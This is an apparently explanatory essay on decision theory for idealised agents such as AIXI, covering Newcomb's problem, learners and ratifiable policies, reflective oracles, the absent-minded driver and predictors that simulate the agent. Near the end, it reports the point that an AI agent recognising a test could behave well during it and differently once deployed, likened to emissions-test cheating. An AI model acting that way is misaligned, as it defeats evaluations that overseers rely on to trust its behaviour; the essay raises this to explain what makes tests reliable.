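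Planning and replanning agree here for any weights, because all four hypotheses are action-driven and so the extra term X is zero. They would still agree if we added a policy-dependent hypothesis, such as "full if the agent's policy is to take one box", because the agent sees nothing relevant before its only choice. The presence of a predictor is therefore not enough to make updateless and updating evaluation disagree.

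### What repeated rounds can teach

Suppose the agent plays many rounds against a perfect predictor, starting with the weights 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. It takes one box in the first round, finds the million, and takes both boxes in a later round as a test.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After "one box, full" | After "both boxes, empty" as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always full | 0.40 | 0.727 | 0 |
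| Always empty | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Full if the agent takes one box | 0.15 | 0.273 | 1 |
| Full if the agent takes both | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the middle column would never change. "Always full" and "full if the agent takes one box" both predict a million after every one-box choice, so their ratio stays at 0.727 to 0.273 no matter how many rounds the agent plays. An agent that always one-boxes therefore can't find out whether the predictor responds to it. It may get the million every time and still think it is probably giving up $1,000 a round.

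Is the test worth making? If the box is always full, the agent gains $1,000 in each remaining round by switching to both boxes. If the predictor responds to its choice, the test costs it $999,000 once, and then it goes back to one box. With n rounds left, counting the test, the test pays if

0.727 × 1,000n > 0.273 × 999,000,

which means at least 375 rounds. A Bayes-optimal agent with fewer rounds left keeps taking one box and never learns the truth. With more rounds, it gives up one million to find out.

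The opposite mistake is much cheaper to correct. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty each time, so it can't tell "always empty" from "full if the agent takes one box". Trying one box costs it $1,000 if the opaque box is always empty, and earns it $999,000 more in every remaining round if the predictor responds. Even if the agent considers "always empty" 10,000 times as likely, trying one box is worthwhile with 11 rounds left. This assumes a reasonable prior, because AIXI would never try one box under a dogmatic prior that attaches a large enough penalty to doing so.

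### The argument from learning

Newcomb's problem usually assumes that the agent already knows the predictor is reliable. A realistic agent would have to learn this, most simply by playing repeatedly. On one view, the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory matters much less once the agent has to learn. An agent that learns from rewards will learn to take one box because doing so earns more money. Its model can still have a causal form, with actions leading to percepts, but the agent fits that model to correlations in its data. In the model, therefore, taking one box causes the money to appear. The model predicts every percept correctly even though this is not what physically happens.

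In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that follows what psychologists call the law of effect. When it faces a Newcomb-like problem, it does whatever preceded high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. Oesterheld proves that such an agent ends up following evidential decision theory, and describes the proof as trivial.

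The argument assumes the agent has past problems to learn from, so it doesn't settle what to do the first time. It is also weaker when the boxes are transparent. AIXI has no program for the true rule, but it could learn a substitute, such as "the box is full if the agent took only one box the last time it was full". An agent that believes this and cares about later rounds leaves the $1,000 behind each time. A perfect predictor then keeps filling the box, so the substitute stays accurate.

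It breaks down in the last round, where the agent has no later box to protect and so would take both if it saw a full one. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind even in the last round would have earned $1,000,000. Learning about this in advance would make things worse. If the agent had seen that players like itself always find the last box empty, it would have nothing to protect in the round before, so it would take both boxes there too, and the same reasoning could spread back towards the first round.

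With an opaque box, an agent that has learned "full if I take one box" expects the rule to hold in the last round too, so it has no reason to change.

### Learners and ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about learning. They studied value-based learners, which estimate the future discounted reward for each action in each state, called a Q-value. After each step, the learner moves the Q-value of its chosen action partway towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of what follows.

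They considered two common ways of picking actions from these estimates. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another one. A softmax learner gives every action a positive probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimate and the temperature β controls how much the learner explores. In most of their analysis, ε and β shrink towards zero, so exploration becomes rare.

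Bell and colleagues prove that a learner's final policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that all its actions are best given the policy itself. The proof covers the states the learner keeps visiting, and assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the learner becomes greedy in the limit. If another action were better under the final policy, accurate estimates would rank it higher, and the learner would move towards it.

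In their version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner takes one box 90% of the time. One-boxing then averages 9 and two-boxing averages 14, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing. Once it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages drop to 1 and 6, and two-boxing still looks better by 5. The learner approaches the worse policy even though each estimate along the way can be correct.

This is compatible with the argument from learning because the two predictors are different. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate. They accept that an ordinary decision process can model this case. When a learner explores by taking both boxes, a good predictor has usually foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so the learner estimates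 a higher value for one-boxing. In their own version, the predictor knows only the probabilities, so an agent that nearly always one-boxes usually gets 15 when it does take both. They consider this version more realistic for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly even if someone who reads its source code knows the probabilities.

A learner that explores less may avoid the trap. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes are equally good under that policy, whatever the value of the actions it never takes. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including always taking one box. If a learner's estimates are accurate only for actions it takes infinitely often, Bell and colleagues can show only that its final policy is weakly ratifiable. The learner could therefore settle on one box because it stopped trying both.

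Ratifiability doesn't guarantee that a policy is good or unique. In one of their examples, an opponent draws its action from the same policy as the agent. The agent gets a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both strongly ratifiable, but the second earns half as much. A third strongly ratifiable policy chooses a with probability 1/3 and has an expected reward of only 2/3.

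### When learners never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose between the cities with a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner with a small ε always strongly favours one city, so it can't converge to that policy. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward is about 0.2, compared with 5 for the fair coin.

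Softmax learners can choose evenly between actions, and in many problems they settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability y, Damascus is worth 10y and Aleppo 10 − 5y. These are equal at y = 2/3, which is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one, with a value of about 6.67.

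The learner's temperature in round n was n^(−α), so a larger α made it cool faster. Bell and colleagues ran it 20,000 times for each value of α at intervals of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each value at finer intervals between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. A learner that always went to Aleppo would get 5, so this cut-off separates that outcome from the mixed policy. The learner converged reliably if it cooled slowly enough, and the success rate had a distinct kink at α = 0.5.

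But slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which mixing evenly is the only strongly ratifiable policy. When a softmax learner gets close to an even mixture, its estimates push it away. Bell and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the learner almost surely never converges.

They suspect that something similar happens when the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. They could not prove that learners fail to settle. In five plotted runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, the agent kept switching between actions, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before.

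Unlike these learners, AIXI uses whole programs as hypotheses and plans to the end of its life. It could notice a pattern such as "the reward for two-boxing falls as I do it more often". But it still can't represent a reward that depends on the probabilities of its present choice, and it can't adopt the fair-coin policy in Death in Damascus because it never randomises. If Death could forecast AIXI's choice exactly, AIXI would get 0 every time, and the hypothesis "the reward is 0 whatever I do" would fit all its data.

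A learner can avoid the limitation by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider, but they leave open how practical the approach is. Aryal and colleagues use a fixed list of candidate policies, some of them random, and report that their agent also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus. As in their Newcomb experiment, the agent knows the rules in advance.

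### Changing the agent to make the environment learnable

In Bell and colleagues' framework, the environment can depend on what the agent would do in situations that differ from the actual one only in the latest observation. The extended environments of Alexander and colleagues have no such limit.

One of their games rewards the agent for ignoring its past rewards. In each turn, the environment computes what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets 1 if its actual action matches and −1 if it doesn't. An ordinary learner finds this hard to predict because the target depends on how the learner itself would behave after a hypothetical history.

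Alexander and colleagues propose a small change to the agent, which they call a reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts as usual. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. The change makes no difference in an action-driven environment, because a deterministic agent's real history always passes the check.

In the game, however, the change makes a large difference. A learner that responds to rewards eventually takes an action it would not have taken if the rewards had been zero. The invented history then fails the check, so the simulated agent repeats its first action forever. The environment then gives a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other, which an ordinary learner can learn. Alexander and colleagues report that the change seems to improve some standard algorithms in games of this type. It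 works by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour trivial, so it would not help with a predictor that rewards a particular response, such as paying in counterfactual mugging.

### Predicting an agent that no program can compute

So far, the predictor has been able to forecast AIXI's choice. But AIXI is uncomputable, and all the environments in its prior are computable, so none of them can contain an exact simulation of it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes this as typical: a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives some weight to the environment the agent is really in, including any other agents there. A world that contained a second AIXI, or a perfect simulation of one, would fall outside AIXI's prior. (Reflective oracles offer a way around this limit.)

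No program can correctly predict AIXI's action after every possible history, but a computable predictor can still be right in every round the two actually play. If AIXI has learned that one-boxing earns more, the forecast "it will take one box" is correct each time and takes almost no computation.

A predictor can also extrapolate from past behaviour, which leaves the environment action-driven. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking one box now costs $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so an agent with geometric discounting should take one box if its discount factor γ is above 0.001. With Bell and colleagues' rewards of 5 and 10, the threshold is 0.5.

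Against an extrapolating predictor, an agent that replans every round acts the same as one that plans once at the start. With a fixed lifetime and no discounting, either agent takes one box until the last round, then takes both and collects $1,001,000. The agent can also learn that the predictor is only extrapolating by taking both boxes after a round of one-boxing and finding the opaque box full, since a predictor that foresaw the switch would have left it empty.

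A third kind of predictor runs a computable approximation of AIXI. This environment is action-driven too, because the approximation is a fixed part of the predictor's program, which would make the same forecasts even if a different agent were playing. AIXI's prior therefore includes this program, but the program sets the contents of the box using only the history so far. If AIXI were certain it faced this program, it would treat the forecast as independent of its present choice and take both boxes, unless that choice affected later rounds.

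AIXI's behavior in practice depends on which programs fit its data. Suppose the approximation is right 99% of the time. The short hypothesis "full if I take one box, with 1% errors" describes the data well, and while it has most of the weight, AIXI takes one box and averages $990,000. The predictor's actual program also predicts the errors, so it gains about 0.08 bits per round on the short hypothesis. If the actual program is 1,000 bits longer, the two have equal weight after about 12,400 rounds. After about 120 more, the short hypothesis has a weight of about 0.001, which is too little to justify one-boxing for a single round's payoff.

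If AIXI then switches to taking both boxes and the approximation forecasts the switch with the same accuracy, AIXI's average payoff falls to $11,000. This rough calculation assumes that no shorter program explains the errors and that the present choice does not affect later forecasts, but it shows how a more accurate model of the predictor could leave AIXI worse off. Planning from the start would not prevent the loss, because AIXI's prior treats the approximation as independent of its policy. An agent using Dai's rule could treat the approximation's output as partly dependent on its own, but it would need to estimate how closely the two agree.

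## What happens when the environment contains copies of the agent?

A copy of an agent is a second system that runs the same policy. The copy may be another player with its own rewards. In that case, the proof that planning and replanning agree still applies, provided we hold the copy's policy fixed. Alternatively, the agent may face the same situation more than once in a single world without being able to tell the occasions apart, because it forgets or because someone runs a simulation of it. The proof then fails, because it requires that a run pass through each history at most once.

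### A prisoner's dilemma between identical agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's reward when the other player is its copy.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the copy cooperates with probability y, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3y to the agent, and defecting is worth 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y, so defecting is always better by 1 + y. With its policy fixed, the copy is part of an action-driven environment, so the agent should defect under both updateless and updating evaluation. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

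Now suppose the agent chooses one policy for both players. If that policy cooperates with probability x, and the two randomise independently, each player expects

3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x².

This rises from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1, so the best policy is to cooperate. An agent using Dai's rule reasons this way because a copy that runs the same algorithm on the same input must return the same output. Neither player has observed anything, so updating plays no part, as in Newcomb's problem, and the two answers differ only in what each calculation holds fixed.

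The argument for choosing one policy for both copies is that two deterministic copies in the same position make the same move, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Neither can get the reward of 5 that makes defection attractive. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still defect, because the agent's move doesn't cause the copy's move. The argument for cooperating also requires that both copies receive the same input, or that the agent choose its replies to all inputs together, as UDT1.1 does.

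If the game repeats, even an agent that holds its copy's policy fixed may cooperate. Suppose the copy cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. With geometric discounting, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting from the start is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is better if γ is above 1/2. This copy responds only to moves the agent has already made, so replanning still gives the same actions as the original plan.

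When AIXI plays against a second AIXI, no program in its prior contains the other player, because AIXI is uncomputable. But if the two use the same universal computer and tie-breaking rule, and each sees the other's moves, then they start with the same history, make the same first move, receive the same percept, and stay identical from then on. The very short program "the other player makes the same move as I do" therefore fits everything either of them sees.

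To see how this could lead to cooperation, suppose AIXI considers only this program, with weight m, and "the other player always defects", with weight 1 − m. It has n rounds left. Defecting throughout is worth n under both hypotheses. Cooperating once as a test, then continuing with whatever works, is worth 3n if the other player mirrors AIXI and n − 1 if it always defects. The test pays if

m > 1/(2n + 1),

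which is 1/3 for a single round and about 0.005 for 100 rounds. Both players make the test in the same round, both get 3, and both discard "always defects". AIXI would then cooperate even in the last round. A realistic prior contains many other hypotheses about how the other player reacts, so AIXI need not end up cooperating. If the two agents used different universal computers, their moves could also diverge.

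### An oracle for agents that reason about each other

An agent that treats its copy as a separate player needs a hypothesis containing an agent as powerful as itself, which is hard to arrange. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates the difficulty with policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian who believes its opponent uses one of these policies will also use one of them, so two such players can have correct beliefs about each other. If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move, the Bayesian's best policy is no longer in the set.

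The players can't predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions they may be unable to compute. It answers questions of the form "given input x, does machine T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

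Random answers let the oracle avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

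The oracle also handles programs that stop producing output, by assigning their missing probability to possible outputs. We can therefore list every environment that a randomising program can generate with the oracle's help. This list includes the mixture of all the environments on it, as well as the computable games in which the other players are Bayesian agents with a prior over the same list.

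Such an agent needs only one question to choose between two actions, α and β. Let V(α) and V(β) be their values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when α is better. It asks whether the probability exceeds 1/2, takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. Calculating the two values ever more precisely would never confirm an exact tie, but the oracle can simply answer at random.

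Ties matter in matching pennies, where the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails. If q were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and q would be zero. If q were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make q equal to one. So q must be 1/2, and by the same argument the first player must randomise evenly too. Neither player has a reason to prefer randomising, but the oracle's random answers make both do so.

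A reflective oracle can't in general reveal whether a program will halt. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct one that is limit computable, so an algorithm can approximate it.

### Convergence to equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that if all players know the game and each other's policies, and can use the oracle, then there is a set of policies in which each is optimal given the others. These policies are best responses even after histories that never occur.

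Players that have to learn the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if their priors include the truth. In the paper's example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3. Either could win every round by predicting the other, but neither ever tries because each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own routine.

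Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this trap. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all the players do this, then for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches one. The players don't need to know the game or even that the others exist. But they learn only what happens along the path of play, and may remain wrong about what would happen elsewhere.

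*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to any finite number of actions and shows that ordinary Bayesian players sometimes need no extra exploration. These players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs in an infinitely repeated game, see each other's moves, and have a prior that covers every strategy computable with the oracle. The players needn't know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to what the 2016 paper claimed.

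All these results require the players to share an oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real-world players. They suggest the assumption might suit members of a common culture or subagents within one mind. Exact copies seem a more natural case, since whatever serves as the oracle in one copy would also be present in the other.

But reaching an equilibrium doesn't make copies cooperate. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the environment a player faces depends on the other players' policies and not on its own. Reflective oracles make it possible to have accurate beliefs about an equal, but a player with those beliefs still treats the equal's policy as fixed. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle for agents that include themselves in the universe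 they model.)

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver problem in 1997. A driver comes to two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

His policy can only be a probability p of continuing, because he must use the same rule at both exits. Its value at the start is

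V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The absent-minded driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when he continues with probability p = 2/3. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he does better by randomising. AIXI could not be in his position, because its history gets longer every cycle and so is never the same at two different moments.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes more practical cases, such as a company installing the same recommendation program on many phones that can't communicate for a day. If the company wants to learn what users like, a deterministic policy would be wasteful because it would show everyone the same content. Treating all the installations as one forgetful agent explains why the policy should randomise, which an agent with perfect memory and a single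 prior never needs to do.

What does the driver think when he reaches an exit? Under the best policy, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on 2/3 of trips. If he weights each exit by how often he reaches it, the probability that he is at the first is

1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6.

This is a self-locating belief, meaning a probability over which of several indistinguishable moments is the present one.

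Suppose he now replans for both exits and considers continuing with a new probability q. If he is at the first exit, the new plan is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. The average is

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²,

which is highest at q = 1/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect. If he always used 1/3, the value of his policy at the start would fall from 4/3 to 1.

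His policy would not stay at 1/3 either. A driver who always continues with probability 1/3 should think he is at the first exit with probability 0.75, and he then prefers q = 1/2. Only continuing with probability 4/9 remains unchanged under this way of replanning, and that policy is worth about 1.19 at the start. Battigalli (1997) explains how this differs from Strotz's problem of changing discount weights. The driver's preferences over outcomes never change, but his best plan can still be time-inconsistent.

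Suppose instead that he changes only his present action and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit he meets.

| | At the first exit (0.6) | At the second exit (0.4) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both actions are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the original plan. This way of choosing follows causal decision theory, because exiting now doesn't cause him to exit at the other junction.

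### Two beliefs and two kinds of deviation

The driver who replans for both exits miscalculates. The 0.4 in his calculation comes from the old policy, under which he often reaches the second exit. His new policy would get him there only 1/3 of the time, but he still gives the possible reward of 4 its old weight.

He could avoid this by using a different self-locating belief. The two main candidates are named after answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this problem, a researcher wakes a subject once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erases her memory of any earlier awakening. Thirders weight possibilities by the number of awakenings, so on waking they assign heads a probability of 1/3. Halvers weight each possible run by its own probability, regardless of how many awakenings it contains, so they assign heads 1/2.

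Halving divides each run's probability evenly between the exits the driver reaches in that run. Under the best policy, he leaves at the first exit in 1/3 of runs and reaches both exits in the other 2/3, so the probability that he is now at the first exit is 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. With each belief, the result depends on the kind of deviation.

| Belief | Changes only the present action | Changes his policy at both exits |
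| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirding | Indifferent: 1.6 either way | Prefers to continue with probability 1/3 |
| Halving | Prefers to continue: 5/3 against 4/3 | Prefers to continue with probability 2/3 |

The lower right entry uses the run probabilities that the new policy would produce. Since the driver always reaches at least one exit, he maximises 4q − 3q², as he did at the start. Tewolde and colleagues associate this combination with evidential decision theory, in which the driver takes his present choice as evidence of what he does at the other exit.

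The driver sticks to the best policy if he combines thirding with causal decision theory or halving with evidential decision theory. With the other two combinations, he departs from it. This doesn't settle which belief is correct, because whether a belief leads to good choices depends on the decision theory used with it.

Tewolde and colleagues note that if the agent meets each situation at most once in any run, thirding and halving give the same probabilities, and causal and evidential decision theory give the same recommendations in their framework.

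### Why the optimal policy passes a causal test

The driver's indifference at p = 2/3 is an example of a general theorem about memoryless environments, in which the agent's action can depend only on its current observation. In these environments, every policy that is optimal at the start is also consistent with causal decision theory, if the agent weights its possible locations by how often it expects to be in them. Tewolde and colleagues reprove the result and credit earlier versions to Piccione and Rubinstein and to Oesterheld and Conitzer.

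Let F(s) be the expected number of times the agent visits location s under its policy π, and let F(o) be the sum of F(s) over all locations where it receives observation o. When the agent sees o, it assigns each such location s the probability F(s)/F(o). Let E(a) be the reward it then expects from taking action a this once and following π everywhere else.

Now shift a small probability δ from action b to action a whenever the agent sees o. The effect on the policy's value at the start is

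V(π′) − V(π) = δ · F(o) · [E(a) − E(b)] + terms in δ² and higher powers.

If π sometimes takes b when E(a) is greater than E(b), then moving a small enough probability δ from b to a raises the policy's value, so π is not optimal. An optimal policy therefore takes only actions with the highest expected reward.

The formula closely resembles the one for action-driven environments. F(o), an expected number of visits, has replaced W(h), the probability of reaching a history. There was no remainder in the earlier formula, because no run visited h twice. Here the higher powers of δ come from runs in which the agent changes its action on two or more visits, which a causal agent never considers. For the driver, changing p by δ changes the policy's value by

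(4 − 6p)δ − 3δ².

At p = 2/3 the first term is zero, which is why he is indifferent. The second term is negative, so changing his policy at both exits would make him worse off.

The theorem assumes that all the copies want the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theory rejects the best common policy because each copy cares about its own reward. Suppose instead that each copy values the average of the two rewards, perhaps because a coin will decide whose reward counts. If the other copy cooperates with probability y, cooperating is worth 2.5 + 0.5y and defecting is worth 1 + 1.5y. Cooperating is then better for every y, even though the agent still treats its copy's policy as fixed.

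### Policies that are stable but not optimal

Causal decision theory can also permit bad policies. Suppose the agent wakes twice, can't tell the two awakenings apart, and chooses A or B each time. It receives 1 in total if it chooses A both times, 2 if it chooses B both times, and nothing if it chooses each once.

Always choosing A is stable because, at either awakening, the agent expects to choose A at the other, which makes A worth 1 and B worth 0. An updateless agent compares the two complete policies and chooses B, for a reward of 2. Bell and colleagues' learners can get stuck on the worse policy in a game with the same payoffs.

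One of the games that Tewolde and colleagues construct has a policy that satisfies causal decision theory even though a small change would improve it. To earn a reward of 5, the agent must take action L at one decision point and R at a later one that looks the same. An agent that always takes a third action, C, gets nothing, and it cannot earn the 5 by departing from C only once. But if it moves a small probability ε from C and splits it equally between L and R, its expected reward is 5 × (ε/2)² = 5ε²/4. This gain is proportional to ε², so evaluating one departure at a time does not reveal it.

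Evidential decision theory with halving does better in both games, because it considers changing the action at every indistinguishable point together. It can still fail when the copies receive different observations. Suppose the agent sees a red light at one awakening and a green light at the other, with the payoffs for A and B as before. If its policy is to choose A after both colours, changing its response to either colour alone would reduce its reward from 1 to 0. Dai replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1 because of the same problem.

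Tewolde and colleagues prove that optimal policies always pass this evidential test, and that any policy that passes it also passes the causal test. Neither implication holds in reverse.

One reason to settle for a stable policy is that an optimal one can be very hard to find. An agent with perfect memory can work backwards through its decisions, one history at a time. When the agent forgets, its choices at different points interact, and Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every case. Policies consistent with causal decision theory are the points where small changes give no first-order improvement, which makes them suitable targets for gradient ascent.

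Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several search methods on 61 such problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it runs to completion did so only on tiny problems. Gradient methods handled much larger ones. Regret-matching algorithms, which favour actions that would have done better so far, were usually faster by orders of magnitude and found policies at least as good, often strictly better. Even these algorithms search for stable policies, which are not guaranteed to be optimal.

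Stable policies also exist when there are several forgetful players. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves this for an approach that treats a player at each decision as a separate self, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states it for equilibria based on causal decision theory. However, a game between a forgetful player and others may have no Nash equilibrium.

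### Predictors that simulate the agent

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice by running a copy of it. If the copy sees what the real agent would see, neither can tell whether it is the copy or the real agent, so the predictor creates a repeated situation. The agent's self-locating belief can then partly replace updateless evaluation.

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor first shows a simulated agent a full box, and puts $1,000,000 in the real agent's box only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave it, and both copies care about the real agent's money. On seeing a full box, the agent gives equal probability to being simulated and being real. Leaving the $1,000 earns the real agent $1,000,000 in either case. Taking both boxes earns the real agent $1,000 if the agent choosing is simulated, because the real box will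 then be empty, and $1,001,000 if it is real, for an average of $501,000. A causal agent therefore leaves the $1,000.

This agent updates on seeing that the box is full and considers only the effects of its present action. It still chooses as an updateless agent would, because its action may cause the prediction.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega simulates the agent only if the coin lands tails. It tells the simulated agent that the coin landed heads, asks for $100, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the simulated one pays. An agent that hears "heads" is then equally likely to be the real agent after heads or the simulated agent after tails. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth

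0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. This is also what paying was worth before the toss. The agent hasn't ruled out tails, because hearing "heads" is what it would experience in either case.

If the agent instead gives probability s to being simulated, it should pay when

10,000s > 100(1 − s),

or when s is above 1/101, slightly less than 1%. Even a fairly confident belief that it is real is therefore not enough to justify refusing.

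Omega might run the simulation before every toss. The agent that hears "heads" could then be the real agent after heads, a simulation followed by heads, or a simulation followed by tails. Weighting these equally, as a thirder would, makes paying worth (−100 + 0 + 10,000)/3 = $3,300. The agent faces the request 1.5 times per toss on average, which again gives 1.5 × $3,300 = $4,950. Extra copies change the agent's beliefs but not which action it prefers.

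These calculations assume that a simulated agent cares about money it will never receive. If each copy cares only about what happens to itself, paying gains the simulated agent nothing and loses the real one $100. AIXI is in this position because it maximises the rewards it receives as percepts. It would pay only if it expected the simulation to reward the payment.

A causal agent also refuses to pay if it knows that Omega made its forecast without running anything the agent could mistake for itself, for example by proving a theorem about the agent's program or relying on records of similar agents. The agent then knows that it is real and that the coin landed heads, so it has no reason to pay. An updateless agent still pays, as long as the forecast depends closely enough on its policy.

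An agent that can tell the two situations apart may do better still. Suppose it notices a flaw in the simulation that Omega has overlooked. It can pay when it sees the flaw and refuse otherwise. This policy is worth $5,000 at the start, $50 more than always paying, and it makes Omega's forecast wrong. If Omega corrects the flaw, the agent again cannot tell which copy it is.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that people who test AI agents in simulated environments face the same problem. An agent that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently once deployed, much as software in some Volkswagen diesel cars lowered emissions only during emissions tests. A test is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot distinguish the simulation from the real world and does not remember whether it has acted in a simulation before.

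## Can a universal agent be built that handles predictors and copies?

AIXI's hypotheses don't let the environment respond to AIXI's policy, and its updates discard the rewards of branches that did not happen. An agent might overcome these limits by committing itself early, by treating its own actions as evidence, by judging sets of hypotheses by their worst case, or by combining a universal prior with updateless evaluation. An agent using any of these four approaches can take one box in Newcomb's problem, but the approaches differ on counterfactual mugging.

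### Committing before the forecast

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract. The contract makes it pay $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, so an agent that has signed does better taking only the opaque box, whatever that box contains. In their calculation, signing makes the predictor forecast one-boxing. If the agent doesn't sign, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

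| Policy | Value to a causal agent | Value to an evidential agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't sign, take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The causal agent signs, since $700,000 is more than $501,000. The evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it does not need the contract.

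The figure of $501,000 assumes that the causal agent gives the opaque box an even chance of being full. If the agent instead gave a full box probability p, it would value taking both boxes without a contract at 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, and it would sign only if p were below 0.699. With a higher p, it would keep its $300,000, take both boxes and probably find the opaque one empty.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter note that the causal agent signs the contract only if it gets the chance before the prediction. After the prediction, the contract still costs $300,000 but can't change what is in the box.

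AIXI could use such a contract too. The signature is part of the history, so a program can read it and fill the box without access to the rest of the policy. The contract thus makes the environment depend on the agent's actions rather than its whole policy. This works even with transparent boxes, as long as the predictor waits for the signature.

An agent that expects someone to copy it can bind itself in the same way. If it commits to cooperating with its copies, both copies inherit the commitment and each gets a reward of 3 instead of 1. It has a reason to do this only if it cares about the copies' rewards. Once the copies exist, each can bind only itself, and a causal agent sees no gain in that.

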